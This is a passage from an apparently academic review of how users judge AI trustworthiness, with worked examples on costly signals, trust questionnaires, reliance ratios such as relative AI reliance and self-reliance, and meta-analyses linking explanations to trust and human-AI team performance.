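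The direct way to test calibration is to vary the model's quality and check whether users' judgements change with it. Jacovi and colleagues would test for warranted trust in the same way. Since this takes considerable resources, Liao and Sundar offer a shortcut. A cue is more likely to be calibrated if its users are able and motivated to analyse it, or if it does not trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. Whether a rule is unfounded depends on who uses it. An experienced doctor can reasonably take an app's agreement with her own diagnosis as a good sign. But if a patient's guesses on a yes-or-no question are right only half the time, agreement with them provides no information about the app.

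Developers can also design a system so that a common mental shortcut leads to better judgments of trustworthiness. People tend to give too much weight to their first impression, so Liao and Sundar suggest showing performance information when a user first opens the app.

### Why cues that cost more can be harder to fake

Calibration testing doesn't stop a vendor from lying. To discourage deception, Liao and Sundar borrow from theories of costly signalling, which biologists and psychologists use to explain why animals and people often signal honestly even though they could gain by cheating. A signal stays reliable if producing it takes resources that an individual without the advertised quality can't spare. Liao and Sundar therefore want the AI industry to favour trustworthiness cues that take substantial resources to produce, such as a record of successful audits, certification by an established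 board or thorough documentation. A good audit record, for example, takes time and effort to build, unlike an accuracy figure, which anyone can print.

An expensive sign of quality is credible only if its cost deters the makers of bad systems more than the makers of good ones, because a rich vendor with a poor model can also afford expensive things. Suppose, using invented figures, that being trusted is worth €500,000 to a vendor and that an audit costs €200,000. If good software passes 90% of the time, its maker can expect to gain 0.9 × €500,000 − €200,000 = €250,000. If bad software passes 20% of the time, its maker can expect to lose €100,000, and so has no reason to apply. But if a display of explanations also costs €200,000 and wins users' trust whatever the quality of the model, both vendors gain €300,000 by building it, and users learn nothing about the model from it. Liao and Sundar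 rank explanation displays as more expensive than accuracy figures, but on this argument the extra expense makes a display more credible only if it is harder to build for a bad model.

Small developers are most at risk from such a certification system. If trust is worth only €150,000 to a small firm, the firm can expect to lose €65,000 on the audit even when its software is good, so it will not apply. Users who have learned to expect a certificate may then reject software that deserves their trust. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that costly requirements could marginalize smaller businesses and create inequalities in the industry, and they expect makers to choose cues they can afford. Audit fees that rise with a firm's size would reduce the problem without making it easier for bad software to pass.

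### The Trustworthiness Assessment Model

*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) examines where a judgement of trustworthiness can go wrong between the system and the user. Its Trustworthiness Assessment Model adapts psychological theories of how people judge each other's personalities. People infer that a stranger is an extravert from colourful clothes and lively conversation, because they cannot see the trait directly. Users judge the trustworthiness of software in the same way, and four factors determine how closely their judgement matches its actual trustworthiness.

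| Factor | Question | How it can fail for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does the cue reflect how good the system is? | The doctor judges it by the vendor's famous brand |
| Availability | Can the user obtain the cue? | The vendor doesn't disclose which hospitals supplied the training films |
| Detection | Does she notice it? | The warning about children's films is behind a faint link |
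| Utilisation | Does she interpret it correctly and give it the right weight? | One mistake on her first day outweighs a test on thousands of films |

The last failure is common. Schlicker and colleagues cite evidence that a few personal experiences influence laypeople more than large-scale tests do, and that an error has more effect early in someone's experience with a system than later.

Separating the factors helps a hospital choose a remedy. Training doctors to read accuracy figures will not help if the vendor has withheld the relevant ones, nor will publishing more figures if doctors never open the manual. Separating the factors also helps determine who is at fault. If a doctor's assessment is justified but inaccurate because no available cue revealed the problem, Schlicker and colleagues would improve the cues rather than criticise the doctor.

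They also argue that actual trustworthiness depends partly on the user's standards. If users require software to do better than they would alone, a novice might rightly find 85% accuracy sufficient while an expert needs 95%. Accuracy can also differ between users who have the same standard. Suppose an app classifies melanoma, a skin cancer, with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin. If a patient with light skin and a patient with dark skin both require 90%, the app is trustworthy only for the first.

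Schlicker and colleagues compare a user's standards to a checklist. The user ticks the requirements she thinks the system meets, crosses out those she thinks it fails and leaves the rest blank. If she sees enough evidence in the system's favour, she becomes willing to trust it, and people who trust easily need less evidence. Whether she then acts on that trust depends on what she could gain or lose. The blanks distinguish a user who lacks information about the system from one who thinks badly of it. For example, two doctors may be equally unwilling to trust the software, one because she knows little about it and the other because she has seen it fail. More information might change the first doctor's mind, but the software would have to improve to change the second's.

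The answers on the list can go out of date. Visser and colleagues, drawing on a 2021 version of the model, conclude that users must keep reassessing a system. Schlicker and colleagues suggest giving some cues an expiry date. For example, an accuracy test result could expire when new patients may no longer resemble those in the test.

### How one person's judgement becomes another's cue

Most users also depend on other people's assessments. A developer tests the software and publishes figures, a certification body reads them and issues a label, a hospital manager sees the label and buys the software, and a doctor hears the manager praise it. Schlicker and colleagues call cues primary if they come directly from the system and secondary if they come from somebody's assessment of it. Secondary cues save everyone from repeating tests, but each person passes on only part of what they know, chosen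 according to their own standards.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 test patients have pneumonia, and the software finds 10 of them without raising a false alarm. It classifies 960 patients correctly, so the developer can truthfully report 96% accuracy. If the developer doesn't mention that the software missed 40 of the 50 sick patients, a certifier who relies on the report may approve the software, and the doctor who uses it will see only the certification label. Secondary cues can also be fraudulent, and Schlicker and colleagues cite the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example.

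### What the second model adds, and where the two differ

Schlicker and colleagues cite MATCH without disputing it, and the two models are largely compatible. Their model adds separate steps for finding and noticing a cue, the user's own standards, and how people pass judgements on to one another. MATCH covers rules of thumb and deliberate deception in more detail, and includes a procedure that designers can follow.

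The two accounts would lead to different advice about certificates. In the HealthChecker example, Liao and Sundar consider Eric's deference to a certificate well founded. Schlicker and colleagues warn that people who see a "trustworthy AI" label may assume that it reflects their own standards, so they want the label to come with a summary of the certifier's standards. For example, if four in five of the melanoma app's test patients had light skin, its average accuracy would be 92%, and a certifier that required an average of 90% would approve it. A patient with dark skin would see the same label as everyone else, although the app is right for only 80% of patients like him.

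The models also differ on what a user's judgement should match. Liao and Sundar hold that the AI model's attributes determine how much users should ideally trust it, although they allow that standards of process integrity vary with the user. Schlicker and colleagues hold that the same attributes can make a system trustworthy for one person and not for another. Their view explains why users can reasonably disagree, but they also accept its odd consequence that a system becomes more trustworthy when a user lowers her standards. A vendor could then make its product more trustworthy by persuading customers to expect less. To prevent this, a hospital could fix its minimum requirements before it looks at any product.

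Neither paper tests its model with users. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, used the Trustworthiness Assessment Model to predict how people at a German university would see its own chatbot, which carried the university's logo and colours. They surveyed 526 students and employees, of whom 116 regularly used both this chatbot and ChatGPT. Those 116 trusted the university's chatbot more, thought it more private and noticed fewer false statements from it. The logo may have served as a cue, but the chatbots also differed in other ways. For instance, the university's chatbot did not use conversations to train models, so users may have been right to think it more private. An experiment that added the logo to one of two otherwise identical chatbots would isolate its effect.

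### Taking an explanation as a sign of ability

Liao and Sundar describe an "explainability heuristic", by which people assume that a system that gives explanations must be capable, without considering what the explanations contain. The idea resembles a finding from a 1970s experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues. A researcher approached 120 people at a library's copying machine and asked to go first. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the researcher gave the uninformative reason "because I have to make copies".

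Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with software. They call an explanation without content "placebic". Thirty people with a background in IT used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch and offered two alternatives. Ten people saw no explanations, and ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the app used the mother's details to calculate her calorie and nutritional needs, and saw its level of certainty for each recommendation.

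| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Detailed explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people claimed to understand the algorithm after reading empty explanations than after reading detailed ones. But six people in the group with detailed text strongly agreed that they trusted the algorithm, compared with three in the group with empty text.

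The groups were too small to establish much, and Eiband and colleagues only describe the results. Even if explanations had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 0 and 4 salads between two groups of ten would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The empty text also promised people the best result if they followed the recommendation, so some of those who chose the salad may have believed that promise rather than responded to text that merely looked like an explanation. Because the app was a mock-up with simulated recommendations, even the detailed explanations described an algorithm that did not exist, so the study compares detailed text with empty text rather than true explanations with false ones.

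Technical knowledge does not seem to prevent over-trust. Liao and Sundar cite *Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues of how data scientists use interpretability tools, as evidence that even sound explanations can cause over-trust. Data scientists are much better able than Eric to examine an explanation, so unfamiliarity with AI would not easily explain their over-trust.

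Other experiments suggest that the content of explanations does matter. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir et al., 2019), participants used a system that classified images and explained each result. They significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human reader. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe et al.), participants judged whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest, with help from an AI. Some saw "bogus" explanations, which were plausible but not faithful. Participants tended to follow their own intuition, and those who saw bogus explanations were less likely to follow the AI than those who saw none.

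People may use the heuristic mainly when they cannot check the content, which would reconcile these results. Anyone can see that a highlighted patch of sky is a poor reason to identify a dog, and most people have opinions about songs, but few can say how a diet algorithm ought to work. This explanation would fit MATCH, in which people rely on rules of thumb when they lack the ability to analyse a cue. But the experiments differ in too many other respects to confirm it, and none involved a decision as serious as a diagnosis. Eiband and colleagues propose repeating their test in a high-risk setting such as medicine.

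A more recent study, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), used language models in place of human readers. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, assessed forecasts of a household's electricity use with and without written explanations. Across five tasks and 2,730 judgements, the explanations never improved accuracy. They appeared to make the models worse at recognising forecasts based on abnormal data, and a comparison with uninformative text indicated that the presence of text, not its content, raised the models' stated confidence. However, when the models had to estimate the size of a forecast's error and already had the underlying figures, adding an explanation made no statistically significant difference to their accuracy (41.7% without, 39.2% with) or their confidence (3.81 without, 3.92 with, out of 5). These results are limited evidence about human readers,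 who may respond to text differently.

Liao and Sundar offer another reason why explanations can increase trust in a model that people should not rely on. A user may conclude that a vendor who explains its product is honest, or that the model reasons sensibly, without thinking the model is more accurate. That would be a reasonable response to openness, but researchers who asked a single question about trust could not distinguish it from the explainability heuristic. They would need to ask separately about ability, intentions and process. They would also need a group that sees empty explanations, as Eiband and colleagues recommend, because comparing an explanation with none would not show whether the content made the difference.

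## How understanding, trust and reliance are measured

A hospital can use very different tests to find out whether heat maps help its doctors. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three kinds of evaluation by who takes part and what they do.

An application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with the intended users doing their real task. For example, emergency doctors would read X-rays with and without heat maps, and researchers would count the pneumonias they missed. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people, since a radiologist's note might help more than any heat map. This kind of study gives the best evidence that an explanation serves its purpose, but it takes a lot of experts' time, and the result may not hold for a different task.

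A human-grounded evaluation uses a simplified task that laypeople can do, such as choosing the better of two explanations. It costs less than a study with experts and can include more people. It can be used to test general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time, but it can't show that an explanation will help doctors make better diagnoses.

In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as the number of rules in a rule list or the deletion score of a heat map, without involving people. They can show this way that one rule list is shorter than another, but they need a study with people to show that shorter lists are easier to use. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such evaluations most suitable for types of model that researchers have already tested with people. They also accept them for early-stage methods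 and where experiments on people would be unethical.

Research on reliance mostly uses laypeople. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 of them recruited novices. Seven used a simulated AI system.

### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its outputs. Simulatability is how well a person can do this. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. A doctor who knows that X-ray software outputs "pneumonia" when a film has lettering on it would predict "pneumonia" for a healthy patient's film with lettering. Her prediction would count as correct even though the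 software is wrong about the patient, because the test measures how well she predicts the software's output.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, developed a usefulness score from this idea. People study some images along with the model's outputs, and some of them also see explanations. They then predict the model's outputs for new images. The score is

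usefulness = accuracy after seeing explanations ÷ accuracy without them

If people predict 60% of outputs correctly without explanations and 75% with them, the score is 1.25. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

No one sees explanations during the test itself, because an explanation could give away the model's output. If a heat map were always red for one output and blue for the other, people could predict every output without learning anything about how the model works.

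Colin and colleagues collected data from 1,150 people online and analysed the results of the 723 who passed their checks. Each person saw one of six kinds of heat map, no map, or a control map that marked eye-catching areas without using the model. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images and then predicted the model's output for seven others. The scores below combine all three rounds.

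| Images | What participants had to work out | Heat-map methods that beat no explanation | Highest score | Score of the control map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | The model relied on the background, such as snow | 3 of 6 | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves from two plant families | The model had found differences that laypeople do not know | 3 of 6 | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Red foxes and kit foxes | Why the model often confused the two | 0 of 6 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

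The model was wrong about half of the husky and wolf images, so participants could not predict its outputs well just by recognising the animals. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people who had seen no maps. Plain gradient maps were among the least useful for huskies and wolves but scored highest for leaves, so a vendor cannot assume that a method will help on one task because it did well on another.

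None of the methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because a heat map can mark the ears of both species without showing which aspect of the ears the model responded to.

They also compared usefulness with the deletion score, a common measure of faithfulness, and found that the more faithful maps were no more useful and, if anything, slightly less so. A developer who chose a heat map by its deletion score alone could therefore give users one from which they learn little about the model.

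The maximum usefulness score depends on how well people predict the model without help. In the last round with leaves, people who saw no maps were right 79% of the time, so even perfect predictions would have scored only 1.27. For huskies and wolves, the maximum was 1.59. The score also does not measure whether people can tell when the model is wrong. A patient might learn to predict the X-ray software's outputs but lack the medical knowledge to recognise its mistakes.

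### Judging the explanation and the user's mental model

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) separates the goodness of an explanation from users' satisfaction with it. Researchers who did not build the system judge goodness using a checklist of general qualities, such as clarity. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system after working with it. An explanation can do well on the checklist and still leave a doctor dissatisfied because it answers a question she did not ask.

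Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale asks users to rate statements about an explanation, for example that it has enough detail or helps them judge when to trust the system. To check whether the scale distinguished good explanations from bad ones, they asked eight volunteers to rate explanations of topics such as how cruise control works. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that fell just short of statistical significance with so few raters.

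This was an easy test because the bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors. The volunteers did not rate any fluent, detailed explanations that misdescribed the model, which are more likely to mislead a doctor.

The satisfaction scale measures only how well users feel they understand. To find out whether that understanding is correct, researchers have to examine users' mental models. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, found that few studies did this directly, and that those relied on users' own reports or on interviews after the experiment. In some studies, people rated their mental workload, which is at best indirect evidence of understanding. Other studies used knowledge tests.

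A knowledge test for the X-ray software might include questions about whether the software takes the patient's age into account, or how it would handle a film from another scanner. The doctor's wrong answers would show what she has misunderstood, whereas a usefulness score is only the share of outputs she predicted correctly. Researchers who study operators of autonomous machines ask similar questions during a task. But whoever marks the answers has to know how the software works. If its developers have not discovered that it relies on lettering, they may mark a doctor wrong for saying that it does.

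### Questionnaires about trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications that measure trust in AI use them. The most common questionnaire is the Trust between People and Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust.

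Researchers also use several other questionnaires:

- The Situational Trust Scale has eight statements about trust in an AI system in a particular situation, and a version with six statements covers automated driving.
- McKnight and colleagues' 2002 scale, originally for consumers deciding whether to buy from a website, covers people's beliefs about a system and their intention to depend on it.
- Hoffman and colleagues wrote a trust scale specifically for AI.

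Many researchers write their own questions about trust or ask only one question, which makes it hard to compare studies. Those who use Jian and colleagues' scale often replace "the system" with "the AI" and rarely check whether the scale is still valid. Some researchers ask whether a system is capable or benevolent, which measures perceived trustworthiness, but they may report the result as trust.

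### Whether trust and distrust are one scale or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale because people who rated one high almost always rated the other low (the correlations were about −0.95). Many later researchers therefore reversed the five distrust ratings and averaged all 12 ratings into a single trust score.

Scharowski and colleagues tested this approach with 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and a video of an automated car, and the AI failed in one of the two. When the AI worked, the chatbot answered simple questions correctly and the car drove safely through a city. When it failed, the chatbot said that the sky was brown, or the car approached a crosswalk without seeming to slow down for a pedestrian. After each video, participants filled in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire.

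Average trust was clearly higher for working systems than for faulty ones, at 4.6 versus 2.0 for the chatbots and 4.1 versus 2.1 for the cars. However, the faults were glaring. The study does not establish that a doctor's ratings would change if her software slipped from 90% to 80% accuracy, which is much harder to notice. Finding out would require something like Jacovi and colleagues' test, with smaller changes in the model's quality.

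Scharowski and colleagues then used factor analysis to test how well the answers fitted a model in which the statements measure one attitude, and a model in which they measure two. The one-attitude model fitted badly. It scored 0.157 on an index of error for which they wanted a value below 0.06. The model with separate trust and distrust scored 0.103, which was still too high, but it met their targets on two other indices. The correlation between trust and distrust was −0.70, well short of the −1 expected if they were exact opposites.

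A doctor who has barely used the software can get the same overall trust score as one who knows its strengths and faults well. Suppose the first averages 3 on the trust statements and 2 on the distrust statements, while the second averages 5 and 4.8. Reversing the distrust ratings and averaging all 12 statements gives both doctors 4.25.

The wording of the questionnaire might explain the result instead. All the distrust statements are negative and all the trust statements are positive, and people sometimes misread negative statements. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that this can make one attitude look like two, as other researchers have found with questionnaires about usability. They reply that theory supports the distinction, and that trust and distrust correlated differently with people's emotions. Positive emotions correlated at 0.41 with trust but only −0.17 with distrust.

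A questionnaire with positive and negative statements about both attitudes would help settle the matter. Until then, researchers have good reason to report two scores, because others can combine them later but cannot recover them from a single average.

### Ratings without risk

Trust involves vulnerability, so when a person with nothing to lose agrees that she trusts the AI, she may mean only that she thinks it is usually right. Her answer would then measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust.

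Participants in Scharowski and colleagues' study also rated how risky each scene was, from 0 to 100. They gave the working chatbot the highest trust rating and the lowest risk rating, 8. They may have been reporting that it knew simple facts, without considering whether they would depend on it. The videos of cars showed more danger, but the participants were only watching. Someone who gives a car a high trust rating after seeing a video might still refuse to let it drive her children to school.

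Researchers can add some risk by paying people for correct decisions, though the sums are usually small. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023), a mistake cost participants 12 cents. Doctors who read films from past cases know more about what is at stake, but their mistakes cannot harm those patients. Ratings collected during real use involve real vulnerability, but the hospital then has to protect patients from the errors it is studying.

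Trust ratings also only partly predict behaviour. In an experiment described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who scored higher on McKnight and colleagues' scale followed the AI's advice more often, but the scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. To find out whether doctors rely on software when they should, researchers have to observe their decisions.

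### Two ratios for reliance

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines two simple measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all the user's decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the user changes her answer to match the system's. Neither accounts for whether the system was right. The accuracy of final decisions does, but a doctor who accepts every output of software that is right 80% of the time will also be right 80% of the time without exercising any judgement.

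Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to decide alone, then show them the AI's advice and let them revise their decision. This makes it possible to calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance covers cases in which the user's first judgement was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share of these cases in which she switches to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance covers cases in which her first judgement was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share of these cases in which she holds firm.

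Both ratios leave out cases in which the user and the AI agreed from the start, because in those cases her final answer does not show whether she relied on the AI or on herself.

In a hypothetical example, doctors decide whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia. They first judge the X-rays without the software and then see its output, with or without an explanation. They keep every judgement that matches the output.

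| First judgement and software's output | Patients | Doctors right at the end, without explanations | Doctors right at the end, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the software right | 30 | 18 | 24 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 78 |

The same decisions give very different impressions depending on the measure.

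| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 78% |
| Agreement fraction | 81% | 90% |
| Switch fraction | 52.5% | 75% |
| Relative AI reliance | 60% | 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | 70% | 40% |

The last row shows that doctors became much worse at resisting bad advice, but a hospital that looked only at the first four rows would conclude that the explanations had worked. Accuracy rose only because the software was right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so a general tendency to give in to it did more good than harm. If the software got worse, the same tendency could reduce accuracy.

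Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight. With explanations, doctors diagnosed six more patients correctly in one group and three more incorrectly in the other. Suppose the six avoided unnecessary antibiotics, while the three had pneumonia that the doctors now missed. If a missed pneumonia is again nine times as bad as an unnecessary course of antibiotics, the harm from the three mistakes is more than four times the benefit to the six patients.

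### When the pair does better than the AI alone

The doctors in this example are right about 60 patients on their own and 78 with the software and its explanations. The software alone is right about 80. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition under which the pair would do better than the AI, provided that advice does not change the cases in which the two agree:

relative self-reliance × N₁ > (1 − relative AI reliance) × N₂

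N₁ is the number of cases in which only the person was right at first, and N₂ is the number in which only the AI was right. The left side is the number of correct decisions gained when the person overrides wrong advice, and the right side is the number lost when the person rejects right advice. With explanations, the doctors gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 correct decisions and lose 0.2 × 30 = 6, so the pair is right about two fewer patients than the software alone. If the doctors had kept their correct answers in 7 of the 10 cases, as they did without explanations, the pair would have been right about 81 patients, more than the software alone.

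Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for cases where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Whether reliance counts as appropriate therefore depends on the task as well as the user. If an AI is right about every patient a doctor is right about, she cannot improve on its results, so her reliance would not count as appropriate even if she followed the AI every time it was right. It is clearer to judge appropriate reliance by how the user responds to right and wrong outputs, and to report separately whether the pair does better than the AI alone.

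### Reading the two ratios together

Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. An AI system advised them on 16 reviews, chosen so that its advice was correct for half of them. For one group, LIME highlighted the words that influenced the AI's answer.

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 29.6% | 38.9% |
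| Relative self-reliance | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Average trust rating, from 1 to 7 | 4.45 | 4.40 |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Relative AI reliance rose significantly, while the small fall in relative self-reliance could easily be due to chance. Trust ratings hardly changed, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the effect on behaviour. In the experiment, people with higher trust ratings were more likely to switch to the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

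Without highlights, participants switched in 29.6% of cases when the advice was right and in 28.1% when it was wrong, so they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. Schemmer and colleagues instead take the 71.9% of cases in which participants did not switch to wrong advice as a sign that they were good at recognising it. With highlights, participants switched in 38.9% of cases when the advice was right and in 30.5% when it was wrong. This wider gap suggests that the highlights helped people tell right advice from wrong, but Schemmer and colleagues tested the two rates separately and did not test the gap between them.

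Other experiments show why researchers need to measure responses to right and wrong advice separately. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based on features alone. They also produced lower relative self-reliance than no explanation, much as in the invented case. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

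### What the ratios leave out

Asking people to decide first changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure. A doctor who has committed to an answer may be less willing to give it up, and she has also already thought about the case. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this explains why their participants switched so rarely. In many hospitals, a doctor sees the software's output along with the X-ray, so she may rely on the software more than she would in the experiment. Schemmer and colleagues propose instead predicting each person's first judgement from the decisions of people who worked without AI, but this too is only an approximation.

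Leaving out the cases in which the doctor and the software agree can also hide harm. Suppose a doctor wrongly suspects that a patient with pneumonia has only a cold, and would normally order a blood test to be sure. The software also misses the pneumonia, so she sends the patient home without the test. It did not change her diagnosis, but it removed the doubt that might have led her to correct it. Other ways of counting include such cases. The oldest approach described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* counts every wrong final decision that follows wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person was wrong from the start. By that count, the invented doctors over-relied on the software in 13 of its 20 mistakes when it gave no explanations, and in 16 of 20 when it did.

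Both ratios also need a known right answer and advice that a person either follows or rejects. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that the output of generative AI often meets neither condition. For example, a doctor who asks a language model to summarise a patient's history may keep one paragraph, correct a date in the next and delete the rest.

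## What experiments show about explanations, trust and reliance

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies from 2017 to 2024 to test whether people report more trust in systems that provide explanations. They found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218).

Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. An experiment could still detect an effect of this size. If half the participants saw explanations and half did not, their average trust ratings would differ by about 0.4 standard deviations, or half a point on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.25.

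### Problems with the pooled correlation

The studies' results vary more than the narrow interval suggests. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78.3%, which means that more than three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Given their estimate of those differences, the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.38. A hospital therefore can't use the average to predict how a particular heat map will affect its doctors' trust.

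To check for publication bias, Atf and Lewis drew a funnel plot, which sets each study's result against its precision. If researchers had left small studies with disappointing results unpublished, one side of the funnel would be thinner. The plot looked symmetrical, but they report no statistical test of symmetry, and such plots are hard to interpret when studies differ this much. Their search required both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, abstract or keywords, so it could have missed studies that measured trust, found no link and didn't mention trust there.

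Atf and Lewis report a second result for the same analysis, a correlation of 0.194 with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210. This interval is inconsistent with the reported test statistic of 7.68, which would require one more than twice as wide. The first set of figures is consistent, and its correlation is almost the same.

More seriously, a third of the evidence is hard to assess. Atf and Lewis excluded qualitative studies that did not report statistics, yet they describe 30 of the 90 studies they included as measuring trust by qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. Both statements can be true if those 30 studies also reported suitable numbers, but Atf and Lewis do not explain how they obtained a correlation from an interview.

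Even a precise correlation between explainability and trust would not show that the trust was warranted, because it would be just as high if explanations had raised trust in bad models. It may not show that explanations caused the trust either. When the same people rate a system's explanations and their trust in it, those who like the system may rate both highly. Atf and Lewis describe a Viennese study of an app that calculated people's carbon footprints. Participants appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but trusted the app largely because they believed researchers, not a profit-seeking company, had made it.

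### Reading the model without noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that measured people's decisions. In total, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

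The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who all saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Four groups also saw a model's prediction, which was the same for each group, and a fifth group had no model. The four groups differed only in whether the model used two of the facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or all eight, and in whether participants saw its arithmetic or just its predictions. Because the model was a weighted sum, showing the arithmetic gave participants a completely faithful explanation of its predictions.

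For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw how the two-fact model calculated its predictions were the best at guessing them. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-fact model. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, because the model's predictions were better than the participants' estimates.

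The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's arithmetic corrected this prediction less than those who could not, even though they could work out that the bathrooms alone had added $1.05 million. The result was the same in a second experiment with 750 people, in which the researchers divided the prices by ten in case New York's high prices had confused participants.

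Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the arithmetic had distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In a third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the model's arithmetic were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the arithmetic almost disappeared.

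The evidence about mistakes comes from only two apartments, the invented one and a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Participants in the first two experiments received a flat fee, so a bad estimate did not reduce their pay. Still, the results challenge the assumed sequence from explanation to reliance, because people had a faithful explanation and understood it well enough to predict the model's output, but did not rely on the model more appropriately.

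Participants' stated confidence was also a poor guide to their behaviour. In the first experiment, people who saw the readable two-fact model rated their confidence in it 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw the opaque eight-fact model, but both groups departed from the predictions by the same amount.

### Whether explanations help people and AI work together

In the apartment experiments, the model was better than the participants, so they could have done well by copying it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) instead used tasks on which people and an AI were about equally accurate. Two partners of similar ability have more to gain from working together, provided they make different mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answered questions from a law school admission test.

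People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not increase the gain and instead made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In the invented X-ray example, likewise, a more persuasive explanation made the doctors agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The average shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. Explanations made no significant difference. *AI Knows Best?* (2025),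 a study of tutoring decisions, likewise notes that such teams often do no better than the AI alone.

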